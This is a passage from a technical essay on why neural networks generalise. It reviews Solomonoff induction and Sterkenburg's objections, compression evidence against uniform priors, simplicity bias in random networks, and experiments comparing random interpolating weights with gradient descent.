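This answers part of the objection about languages. If the 24 unseen rows are picked at random after the vantage point is fixed, listing them takes about 161 bits, so the toy language with reversed rules needs a long description. But "follow the white-gills rule for the first 1,000 mushrooms, then reverse it" needs only about ten bits more than the rule itself. M^q gives such a pattern less weight but does not exclude it.

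The learner's predictions also depend on whether it treats past observations as part of the sequence or as background information. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the past is a long run of zeros. A learner that has been predicting the whole run becomes nearly certain of another zero as the run gets longer. A learner that starts afresh, with the run stored in the background information q, must still give a noticeable probability to a one, because it competes with methods judged only on what comes next.

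The theorem only compares M^q with other predictors, so if x has no pattern that any predictor can exploit, M^q does badly along with the rest. The theorem also applies only to log loss. When the loss is the number of mistakes, there is a sequence on which predictions from M^q are wrong every time, although one of the two constant predictions is right at least half the time. No program can compute M^q, so it serves as a benchmark rather than a method.

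### Sterkenburg's objections

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that this programme yields a universal method or much guidance for building real ones. He starts from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor of yes/no sequences, we can construct a sequence in which every outcome is one the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence has a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. Therefore, no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

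Solomonoff's prior avoids the contradiction because it is incomputable. A program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that only rise. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and its estimates can move in either direction, so nobody can tell how close they are. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point, and people cannot carry out the method unless a computable rule decides when. Such a rule makes the predictor computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. If computability does not matter, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer Solomonoff's construction to a plain weighted average of all computable probability distributions, which also learns every computable pattern.

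He also questions what simplicity contributes. The prior succeeds in the long run because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in its class, and it can do this without favouring shorter programs. Replacing the fair coin that generates the programs with a biased one yields the same family of universal priors. If the biased coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten ones is far more probable than a program of five zeros. The guarantee of long-run success therefore holds even when some longer programs get more weight than shorter ones.

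Some advocates of Solomonoff's prior treat it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. Calling current AI an approximation therefore explains nothing without an independent reason for choosing a particular machine. The advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible, and every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

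Ebtekar and colleagues partly answer the point about approximations. Running all programs in parallel, with less time for longer ones, gives a computable method that competes with every rival that is both short and fast. But the extra running time grows exponentially with the rival's length, and for a 100-bit rival the slowdown is a factor on the order of 10^30. Their vantage point also makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but it does not make M^q feasible to compute.

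Sterkenburg calls the finding that neural networks tend to favour compressible functions "interesting and possibly significant", but he objects to treating one particular bias as a stand-in for a universal one. He recommends finding out which assumptions a learner makes and which kinds of data those assumptions suit.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The images also had colours and small watermarks that were related to the answer in training but could mislead in new settings. For each feature, they added the length of the description of a model that uses it to the length of the labels when encoded with that model. Networks should use the feature with the lowest total, and a model with a longer description is favoured only when there are enough examples. The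 predicted dataset sizes at which networks would switch features had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones.

In one set of experiments, more data made the networks switch from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape, which is the reliable feature. In another, more data made them switch from shape to the watermarks. A preference for simplicity therefore helped in one case and hurt in the other. Marty and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by how many examples a network needs to learn it, so their measure of simplicity is specific to these networks. It is enough to predict what the networks do without a universal language.

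### Why compressible data do not justify induction

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the structure real datasets share "nullifies the limitations imposed by no free lunch theorems". This claim has strong empirical support for the problems people have worked on. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that, but object that it cannot explain why anyone should expect the next problem to be similar, since an argument from past success is itself an induction.

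The compression results are strong enough evidence to overturn almost any initial confidence in the uniform prior. Consider a prior that gives each possible file a probability of 2^-b, where b is its compressed length in bits. This prior makes the Amazon reviews more than 10^1,290,000,000 times as probable as the uniform prior does. Anyone who had given the compression prior even one chance in 10^1,000,000,000 of being right would now be practically certain that it was better than the uniform one. Only someone who had given every such alternative a probability of exactly zero could keep the uniform prior.

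However, another prior could assign the same probabilities as the compression prior to every file collected so far and treat all later files as coin tosses. The evidence favours both equally over the uniform prior, so preferring the one in which the pattern continues still needs a reason from outside the data, which is Hume's problem again. The regret theorem does not solve it either, because it compares a learner with its rivals and does not guarantee that the world will remain predictable.

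We can assess the counting argument about AI without solving the problem of induction. If step 2 describes the real chances of different targets, it is an empirical claim, and the measurements contradict it for the datasets people have tested. A forecaster who replies that past datasets are no guide to future ones would need a special reason to make an exception for this evidence, because forecasters already rely on induction when they assume that computers will work next year as they do now.

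## Which functions a neural network computes before training

The compression results are about targets, the rules that people want to learn. The half of the counting argument about developers depends on a different assumption, that a model's behaviour is drawn uniformly from the behaviour space. This assumption is false for neural networks even before training, when their parameters are random.

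Consider a language model with a trillion parameters, each a 16-bit number. Together the parameters take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so they have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings. Each setting specifies one function, so the model can compute at most that many functions. Now count the rules for choosing the next word after a ten-word prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are about 10^47 possible prompts and 50,000 options for each, which makes about 2^(1.5 × 10^48) rules. All but a share of roughly 2^(−1.5 × 10^48) of them are beyond the network. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a similar count for the brain.)

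A uniform prior over functions therefore gives almost no probability to the functions that networks of this size can compute, whether or not the networks are capable. A network that answers every prompt with the word "the" is in the same tiny minority as one that answers well. Developers already know that any network they build computes a function in this minority, so they cannot use the size of the space of all functions to predict whether the network will be capable.

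The restriction to representable functions does not alone explain why networks generalise. The bound for a restricted class of K functions and m examples, √(ln K / 2m), also holds for the class of representable functions, but this class is so large that the bound falls to five percentage points only with about 2 × 10^15 examples. And when there are only a few yes/no features, a modest network can compute nearly every function of them, so the restriction excludes almost nothing. An explanation must also account for how many parameter settings produce each function.

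### From parameters to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term **parameter-function map** for the rule that assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function the network computes with that setting. If every setting is equally likely, a function's probability is the share of settings that produce it, and these shares can be very unequal.

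For a single unit with two inputs, the probability of each function can be calculated exactly. Let x1 be 1 if a mushroom's stem has a ring and 0 if not, and let x2 do the same for white gills. The unit outputs "safe" if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and each of the three parameters is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For the unit to output "safe" for all four kinds of mushroom, b, b + w1, b + w2 and b + w1 + w2 must all be positive. For a given positive b, the pairs (w1, w2) that satisfy this fill an area of (1 + b)² − b²/2, out of a total area of 4. Averaging over b, which is positive half the time, gives a probability of 13/48.

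| Function | Number of such functions | Probability of each with uniform parameters | Probability of each with a uniform prior over functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer for every mushroom | 2 | 27.1% | 6.25% |
| "Safe if both features are present", and its opposite | 2 | 2.1% | 6.25% |
| "Safe if exactly one feature is present", and its opposite | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| Any other function | 10 | 4.2% | 6.25% |

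Larger networks have a further source of inequality, because simple functions leave many of their parameters idle. The mushroom network from the first example has 241 parameters and twenty intermediate units. One unit is enough for the white-gills rule. If the output ignores the other nineteen, their 209 incoming parameters can take any values without changing a single answer. A function that needs all twenty units has no such freedom. (Renumbering the units also leaves the function unchanged, but it does so for complicated functions too, so it does not favour simple ones.)

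A unit has no effect on the output only if the weight connecting them is exactly zero, and a continuous random number practically never is. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem in a proof about ReLU networks, in which each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof shows that a small network can be expanded into a large one in many ways, and that the large network's weights can all vary slightly while its outputs stay nearly the same. The settings that approximate the small network therefore occupy a nonzero volume of the parameter space. Madhow and Wang use this result to study networks that already fit some training data, but the redundancy exists before there are any data.

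The difference from a uniform prior over functions is extreme in large networks. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings. Every function it can compute comes from at least one of them, so if all settings are equally likely, each of these functions has a probability of at least 2^(−1.6 × 10^13). The uniform prior over functions gives each one a probability of 2^(−1.5 × 10^48), which is smaller by a factor of about 2^(1.5 × 10^48).

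### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the probabilities of individual functions in a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of about 3 × 10^-39. They checked that the network can compute almost all of these functions, then drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often the network computed each function.

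If the functions had been uniform draws, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion tries would have been less than one in a billion billion. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128),

a formula with no adjustable numbers. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, which is nearly 4 × 10^36 times the uniform value. The choice between a uniform and a bell-shaped distribution over parameters made very little difference. The sample cannot confirm the formula for the rarest functions, since a function with a probability of 10^-30 would never turn up in it.

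Every function with a high probability was simple, in that a standard compression method could greatly shorten its 128 answers when they were written out in order. Probability also fell as two other measures of complexity rose, the length of the function's shortest logical formula and the sensitivity of its answers to changes in the inputs.

A theoretical bound predicts this pattern. For a map from settings to outputs that itself has a short description, the probability of an output f is at most

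2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of its description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The parameter-function map qualifies, because "fill in the weights and run the network on every input" is a short description. The bound resembles Solomonoff's prior. It does not prove that a map is biased, only that any strong preference must be for simple outputs. The size of the preference had to come from the experiment.

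When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the same network on truly random targets, it did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. This is in line with Wolpert's theorem. The bias helps only with targets that resemble the functions it favours.

### How many features it takes to change an answer

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a related result for wide ReLU networks with any large number n of yes/no inputs. They asked how much one must change an input before the network's answer changes. For a function drawn uniformly from the whole behaviour space, reversing a single well-chosen feature is almost always enough, and reversing features at random takes two tries on average. For a random network, the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least

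√(n / (2π ln n))

features away, and the number of random reversals needed grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3. With 1,000 features, the nearest different answer is nearly five reversals away, and random reversals take about 330 tries.

The reason is that each of the n features contributes only a little to the sum that decides the answer. Reversing one feature moves the network's output by about 2/√n of its typical size. Successive changes partly cancel, so h reversals move the output by about 2√(h/n) of that size, and the change reaches the full typical size when h is around n/4. The proof treats the layers as infinitely wide, but experiments on two-layer networks with about 100 or more features matched its predictions.

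The simple functions that random networks favour are those whose answers are stable under small changes to the input, and a function with a short description may not be stable in this way. The rule "safe if an odd number of features hold" has a short description, but reversing any one feature changes its answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude that random networks compute it with a probability that shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the two-feature example above, it is the rule "exactly one feature", which a single unit cannot compute.

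### The choice of architecture

All these results are for ReLU networks, or work best for them. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether other designs share the bias. They gave many kinds of network random weights, evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid and how well it compressed.

Practically every random ReLU network computed a slowly varying, compressible function, however many layers it had and however large its weights were. Networks that replaced the ReLU with a sine wave or with tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, computed far more complicated functions when they had more layers or larger weights. The number of units per layer had no effect. Two standard components of modern networks reduced complexity: layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network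 to a fixed range, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Multiplying internal signals by one another, as transformers do, increased complexity.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward slow or rapid variation. It adds up sine waves of every frequency, and its parameters set the strength of each wave. With random parameters, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it was practically useless for learning. This is about as close as a working network comes to a uniform prior over functions, and it fails in the way all networks would if the counting argument were correct.

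The preference for simple functions is therefore a property of particular network designs, which people chose because they worked. Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound is consistent with this, because it only limits how probable any single complicated function can be. A network can still spread its probability over so many complicated functions that together they account for most of it.

### Why universal approximation does not explain generalisation

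The universal approximation theorem, proved in several versions around 1989, is a common explanation of what neural networks can learn. It holds that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. This is consistent with the count of a trillion-parameter network's functions, because in the theorem the number of units can depend on the function, whereas the count is for a network of fixed size.

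The universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. It does not specify how many weight settings produce a given function, or which function a network will compute on unseen inputs. ReLU and tanh networks are both universal approximators, yet with random weights they produce very different functions. A lookup table with one adjustable entry per input can represent every function in a finite behaviour space exactly, but it does not generalise, because filling in some entries has no effect on the rest.

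If anything, universal approximation makes generalisation harder to explain. A network that can represent any function can represent every function that fits the training data but is wrong elsewhere. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and others in which image classifiers learned a set of pictures with randomly assigned labels, and training did not take much longer than with the correct labels. The same kind of network generalises well when the labels are correct, so the range of functions it can represent cannot explain why it generalises.

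### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simple functions and good generalisation does not show that one causes the other, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the bias towards simple functions while keeping the design of the network the same. They used tanh networks with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers, and changed only the typical size of the random weights. Large weights put such a network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference for simple functions weakens.

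The researchers trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half. The networks that started with large weights made many more errors on simple targets than those that started with small weights, and both did badly on very complicated targets. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the functions that fit was no better than chance on any target.

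The chaotic networks still had a strong bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as under a uniform prior. This bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with a description of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^-K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. That was nearly the case for the networks with small weights. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), a function with 100 more bits is 2^90 times less probable, but there are 2^100 times as many such functions, so together they are 1,024 times as probable as the simpler ones. A learner with this bias will usually find a function that is too complicated.

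An astronomically large departure from the uniform prior therefore does not establish that networks will generalise, because the bias has to be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions.

Mingard and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with larger starting weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The size of the starting weights also affects how training proceeds, so these experiments do not fully isolate the bias. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of starting weight size on accuracy depends heavily on the training method. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD and very small steps, the network learned at least 99.5% of the training examples in every case, but its accuracy on new images ranged from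 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points. With a well-tuned version of SGD, the gap vanished and accuracy was 94.2%.

Good training can thus erase the effect of badly scaled starting weights. These comparisons don't show that it erases the whole bias, because the parameter-function map depends on the architecture, which Das and colleagues kept the same.

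### Tasks that need more complicated functions

A preference for simple functions can also be too strong. *Neural Redshift* describes networks trained on three versions of a modular addition task. A ReLU network learned the training examples for all three, but generalised only on the version whose answers changed least often. Some networks with other activation functions generalised on all three after the researchers adjusted the complexity of the functions the networks computed before training.

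Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for the same problem in more than 20 datasets. They had a program design a new curve for each task by adjusting about 50 points along it to improve the network's accuracy on held-out examples. For sorting pictures into classes, networks with the new curves were barely more accurate than networks with the ReLU. When the program started from a ReLU, it produced a smoothed version that many networks already use. The usual bias is therefore close to the best available for classifying pictures.

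The ReLU was not the best choice for several other tasks. When the networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of picking one of ten classes, the new curves clearly improved accuracy, and the networks that computed more complicated functions did better. On 16 tabular datasets, standard ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and the new curves closed the gap. A small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly, and ReLU networks fit such jumps poorly. The best level of complexity differed from table to table, and for some tables the ReLU was nearly as good as anything else.

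These results fit the no-free-lunch theorems, because a bias that suits pictures hurts performance on some other data. The harm was modest, though, as ReLU networks did worse than the alternatives on these tables but no worse than guessing.

### Transformers

Nobody has measured the probabilities of individual functions for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The behaviour space is far too large, and even ten billion random transformers would be unlikely to include two that compute the same complete function. Researchers instead study what untrained transformers do on a sample of inputs.

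Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-2 models with random weights, always taking the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Changing the models' activation functions to sine or tanh made the sequences more complex, as it did in simpler networks, while changing them to ReLU made the sequences less complex. Goldblum and colleagues had already found a bias towards simple sequences in untrained GPT-2 models, though it was slight on their measure.

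In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained transformers and recorded which of about 50,000 tokens each one predicted next. If the predictions had been drawn uniformly at random, the most common token would have come up about four times in 10,000 inputs. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token came up as many as 1,020 times. This happens because the layers push the internal signals for different inputs in a shared direction, so the model processes all of them in much the same way. Which token is most common depends on the random starting weights, and traces of the bias remain after training.

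This rules out a uniform distribution over functions for these models, but it is not evidence of a useful bias, because a tendency to give one arbitrary token regardless of the input is simple but not helpful. The effect was much weaker in a small model of another design, LLaMA-2, where the most common token came up only six to nine times.

There is more evidence of a simplicity bias in trained transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) lists studies in which transformers were more biased towards simple functions than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and favoured functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which this bias was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn the correct rule. Most of this work uses small models and artificial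 tasks, and results from trained networks reflect both the architecture and gradient descent.

Mingard and colleagues use the bias that networks have before training to explain why large networks generalise at all. They treat why some networks generalise much better than others as a separate question, and expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training introduces.

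## How random choice and gradient descent compare among networks that fit the data

A network with random weights almost never solves a particular task, even if its behaviour is simple. Training requires the network to fit the training examples, which only a tiny share of weight settings do. Only some of those settings generalise. Either most of the settings that fit also generalise, so almost any method of finding one would work, or gradient descent favours the ones that generalise.

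Researchers compare gradient descent with **guess-and-check**, which draws weights at random until the network fits all the training data. A network that does so is called an **interpolating network**. Guess-and-check therefore amounts to a uniform draw from the weight settings that interpolate. This is the closest anyone can get in practice to the draw described in the counting argument, which is uniform over functions instead of weights.

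Some settings of a network's weights fit the training data perfectly but generalise badly. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others in which an image network perfectly fitted random labels for the CIFAR-10 training pictures. A network that can fit any labels for 50,000 pictures can also fit 40,000 correct labels and 10,000 wrong ones. If the 40,000 correctly labelled pictures are treated as the training set, that network makes no mistakes in training but gets the other 10,000 pictures wrong.

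Ordinary training on correct labels does not end at such a setting, so something other than the network's capacity must decide whether it generalises.

### Why a small solution has so many copies

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess-and-check generalises if some small network labels every input correctly. They call the small network the teacher and the large, randomly drawn one the student. Their main theorem covers weights limited to a fixed number of values, including zero.

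The mushroom problem with 40 yes/no features shows how the proof works. Suppose the student has one layer of 20 intermediate units, which makes 841 parameters, and each parameter takes one of 16 values. One unit is enough to reproduce the white-gills rule. This requires particular values for 43 parameters: the unit's 40 incoming weights, its bias (a constant added to the sum), its weight to the output, and the output's bias. The other 19 units need a weight of zero to the output, which fixes 19 more parameters. The remaining 779 can take any values.

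So at least 16^779 of the 16^841 settings compute the white-gills rule, and a random setting computes it with probability p of at least 1/16^62, or 2^-248. This is very small, but far larger than the probability of 2^-1,099,511,627,776 that a uniform prior over functions gives the rule.

The probability p determines how many examples guess-and-check needs. On average it would hit the white-gills rule itself after 1/p draws, so in effect it chooses from a list of roughly 1/p networks, and the list does not depend on the training data. A network with an error rate of e fits n independent examples with probability (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). The chance that any network this bad on the list fits all the examples is therefore at most exp(−en)/p, which becomes small once n is well above ln(1/p)/e. The exact theorem guarantees an error below e, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

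n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / e.

For the mushroom network, about 18,300 examples guarantee an error below 1% with 95% probability. A standard bound that treats all 16^841 settings alike would require about 233,000. Making the student wider does limited harm, because each extra unit adds 42 parameters but only one of them has to be zero to switch the unit off. In networks with more layers, switching off a spare unit takes more zeros. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an adjustable scaling factor fixes this, because setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit.

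The theorem also limits the share of bad settings. With 40,000 examples, fewer than one in 10^16 of the interpolating settings have an error of 1% or more, except for unusual training sets that are drawn with a probability below 10^-16. A training method that regularly ended at a bad setting would have to favour such settings enormously compared with a uniform draw. Gradient descent does not draw settings uniformly, so the theorem does not rule this out, but such a strong bias would need an explanation.

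All of this depends on many parameter settings specifying the same function, just as many bit strings specify the same program on the machine that ignores any bits it doesn't need. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that short programs lose their advantage if each distinct program counts only once.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on the target. Random labels have no small teacher, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. For real pictures, nobody knows how small a teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for the bound to match the 30% error of ResNet-18, a standard image network, given the size of ImageNet. A network with an eighth of ResNet-18's channels in each layer, and about 241,000 parameters in total, would have to give all the correct labels. They could not check whether such a network exists, because the usual training methods may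 fail to find it even if it does.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

In October 2026, Madhow and Wang extended this result to continuous weights by measuring the volume of the copies instead of counting them. They consider a ReLU network with W units in each layer and D layers, whose weights are a uniform draw from the settings that fit n examples. If a smaller network with width w and depth d already matches the target, then the error of the large network is, with high probability, at most about

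w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. "Error" here means the share of inputs on which the output misses the target by more than a chosen tolerance.

The product wWD is roughly the number of weights that have to stay near particular values. Each layer has about W² weights, but strongly negative biases can hold the spare units at zero, so the weights leading out of those units can take any value. Only the weights leading out of the w working units matter, and each of the D layers has about wW of them.

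The factor d comes from the precision these weights need. A small deviation in one layer can grow in each later layer, so in the worst case the allowed deviation shrinks exponentially with the small network's depth, and the number of digits needed for each weight grows in proportion to d. Madhow and Wang obtain a better rate for some deep networks that are more stable than this worst case.

The division by n comes from the examples ruling out bad settings. A setting with error rate t fits n examples with a probability of about exp(−tn), so the volume of bad settings that fit the data shrinks exponentially with n. Good settings occupy at least about exp(−wdWD) of the whole volume, so they make up most of the volume that fits the data once tn is larger than wdWD.

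The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound improves on counting weights when w × d is much smaller than W. Doubling W doubles the bound but quadruples the number of weights. The theorem holds for whichever small network gives the best result, so nobody has to know w or d in advance.

Madhow and Wang also allow someone to corrupt m of the n labels before the draw. The network must fit the wrong labels too, but repeating them counts as an error. The error is then at most about W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network for each corrupted example, so that its output is wrong there and right almost everywhere else. The guarantee is weak for noisy datasets. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound is about W times that share. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, it comes to ten, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed one.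 At that width, the bound is informative only when fewer than about one in a thousand labels are wrong.

These theorems are about random choice, a learning rule that Madhow and Wang themselves call unrealistic. They show that a network's design can be enough for generalisation without gradient descent. Measuring how much gradient descent helps in practice requires experiments.

### Guess-and-check with a handful of images

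In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and others ran guess-and-check on small image networks and compared the results with SGD. After an adjustment for the size of the weights, networks with similar losses had similar accuracy on new images, whichever method produced them. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD has a secondary effect. This became known as the volume hypothesis, because it holds that most of the volume of weight settings that fit the data is taken up by settings that generalise well.

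Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to badly scaled starting weights. In one test, they used each method to find 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small image network, that correctly classified 16 training examples of handwritten zeros and sevens. Guess-and-check averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images and SGD 83.6% when the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and others had done. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's stayed the same.

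The scale of the weights affects only SGD because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number does not change which class the network predicts. Guess-and-check therefore finds the same classifiers at any scale. But large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero by the time SGD classifies every training example correctly. The gradients are then tiny, and SGD practically stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps changing the network and pushes the boundary between the classes further from the training images.

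Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all the training examples, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. So SGD reaches settings that generalize better than typical interpolating ones, which contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis.

Random choice still did far better than a uniform prior over functions would predict. With two classes, a function drawn uniformly from those that fit would get 50% of new images right. Guess-and-check got 82.8% without any preference among the weight settings that fit, and SGD with good starting weights scored 13.5 points higher. But guess-and-check made more than four times as many mistakes as SGD, with an error rate of 17.2% compared with 3.7%.

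Wider networks improved SGD but left guess-and-check about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth made guess-and-check worse and made SGD worse or left it no better, which suggests that the architecture is the cause. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

The experiments used at most 32 examples because guess-and-check becomes impractical with much more data. A random function fits n yes/no labels with probability 1/2^n, and random networks do not have a dramatically higher chance. For 32 examples, a random function would succeed about once in four billion tries. With ten classes instead of two, it would fit 30 examples once in 10^30 tries.

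### Measuring volumes instead of waiting for luck

Physicists face a similar problem when counting the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a certain energy. They estimate the number by steering a random walk towards rare arrangements and correcting for the steering. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied such methods to networks, treating weights as atomic positions and training loss as energy. They estimated the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and performance on new data.

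At a given low training loss, the most common settings usually did better on new data than the average network SGD produced. The tasks were deliberately small.

- In a classification task with points on two spirals, networks with as few as 116 parameters learned from 40 points.
- A network with 6,661 parameters predicted house prices from half of a set of 1,460 sales.
- A network with 362 parameters classified handwritten digits after training on 250 images.
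- The last layers of a pretrained language model for chemical formulas, with 38,501 parameters, predicted an electronic property of polymers. Here the typical settings were only slightly better than SGD or about equal to it.

The advantage of typical settings shrank as networks became wider. In another spiral task, it disappeared at 1,000 units per layer, or about a million parameters. Yang and colleagues compared typical settings with Adam instead of SGD in that task because SGD did much worse.

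In some arithmetic tasks, gradient descent does much worse than random choice for a while. Networks may fit all the training examples long before they begin to generalise, a delay known as grokking. A conference abstract, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and hardens into glass before its atoms can settle. Gradient descent can likewise trap a network at a setting that fits the examples but generalises poorly, even though typical settings with the same loss generalise well. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a lasting difference. After networks had learned an arithmetic task and then memorised some noisy data, typical settings kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, fell to about 75%.

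These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested that the amount of training data explains the disagreement, and tested dataset sizes between the two extremes.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

Pakman and colleagues used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 settings, and each setting gets some number A of the training images right and some share Q of the test images. The density of states, g(A, Q), is the number of settings for each combination of A and Q. Nobody could count them one by one, but the Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g up to a constant factor. It starts with the same guess for every combination and repeats these steps:

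1. Reverse a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new A and Q.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio exceeds 1, using the current estimates of g. Otherwise go back to the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor greater than 1. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor towards 1 and continue with finer adjustments.

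A plain random walk would spend nearly all its time on the most common combinations. If the walk instead accepts moves according to 1/g and visits every combination equally often, the estimates of g must be proportional to the true numbers. To speed up the sampling, several walks covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

Among settings that get every training image right, g is largest at one value of Q. The density falls so steeply on either side of this peak that a setting drawn at random from this group would almost certainly have a Q close to it. The table compares the peak value of Q with the average accuracy of gradient descent on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Each cell shows the percentage of new images that random choice got right, followed by the percentage for gradient descent on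 the full training set.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
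| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Both datasets have ten classes, so a uniform prior over functions would give 10% accuracy in every cell, regardless of the number of training examples. Random choice with the base network reached 75.0% on MNIST after 600 examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a function drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data would have a probability below 10^-3,600 of doing this well on the 10,000 test images. The counting argument about developers therefore fails here even without gradient descent.

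Gradient descent was better than random choice in every case. For the base network on MNIST, its lead fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that its advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. With little data, the interpolating settings vary widely in accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more data, their accuracies are concentrated in a narrow range closer to what gradient descent achieves.

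The trend is less regular than this account suggests. They also tested SGD with small batches, which makes twelve comparisons for each dataset size. All twelve gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 examples, but four widened again between 300 and 600. The trend also depends on how one measures the advantage. With 30 MNIST examples and the base network, random choice made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. By this ratio, gradient descent's advantage grew on MNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST.

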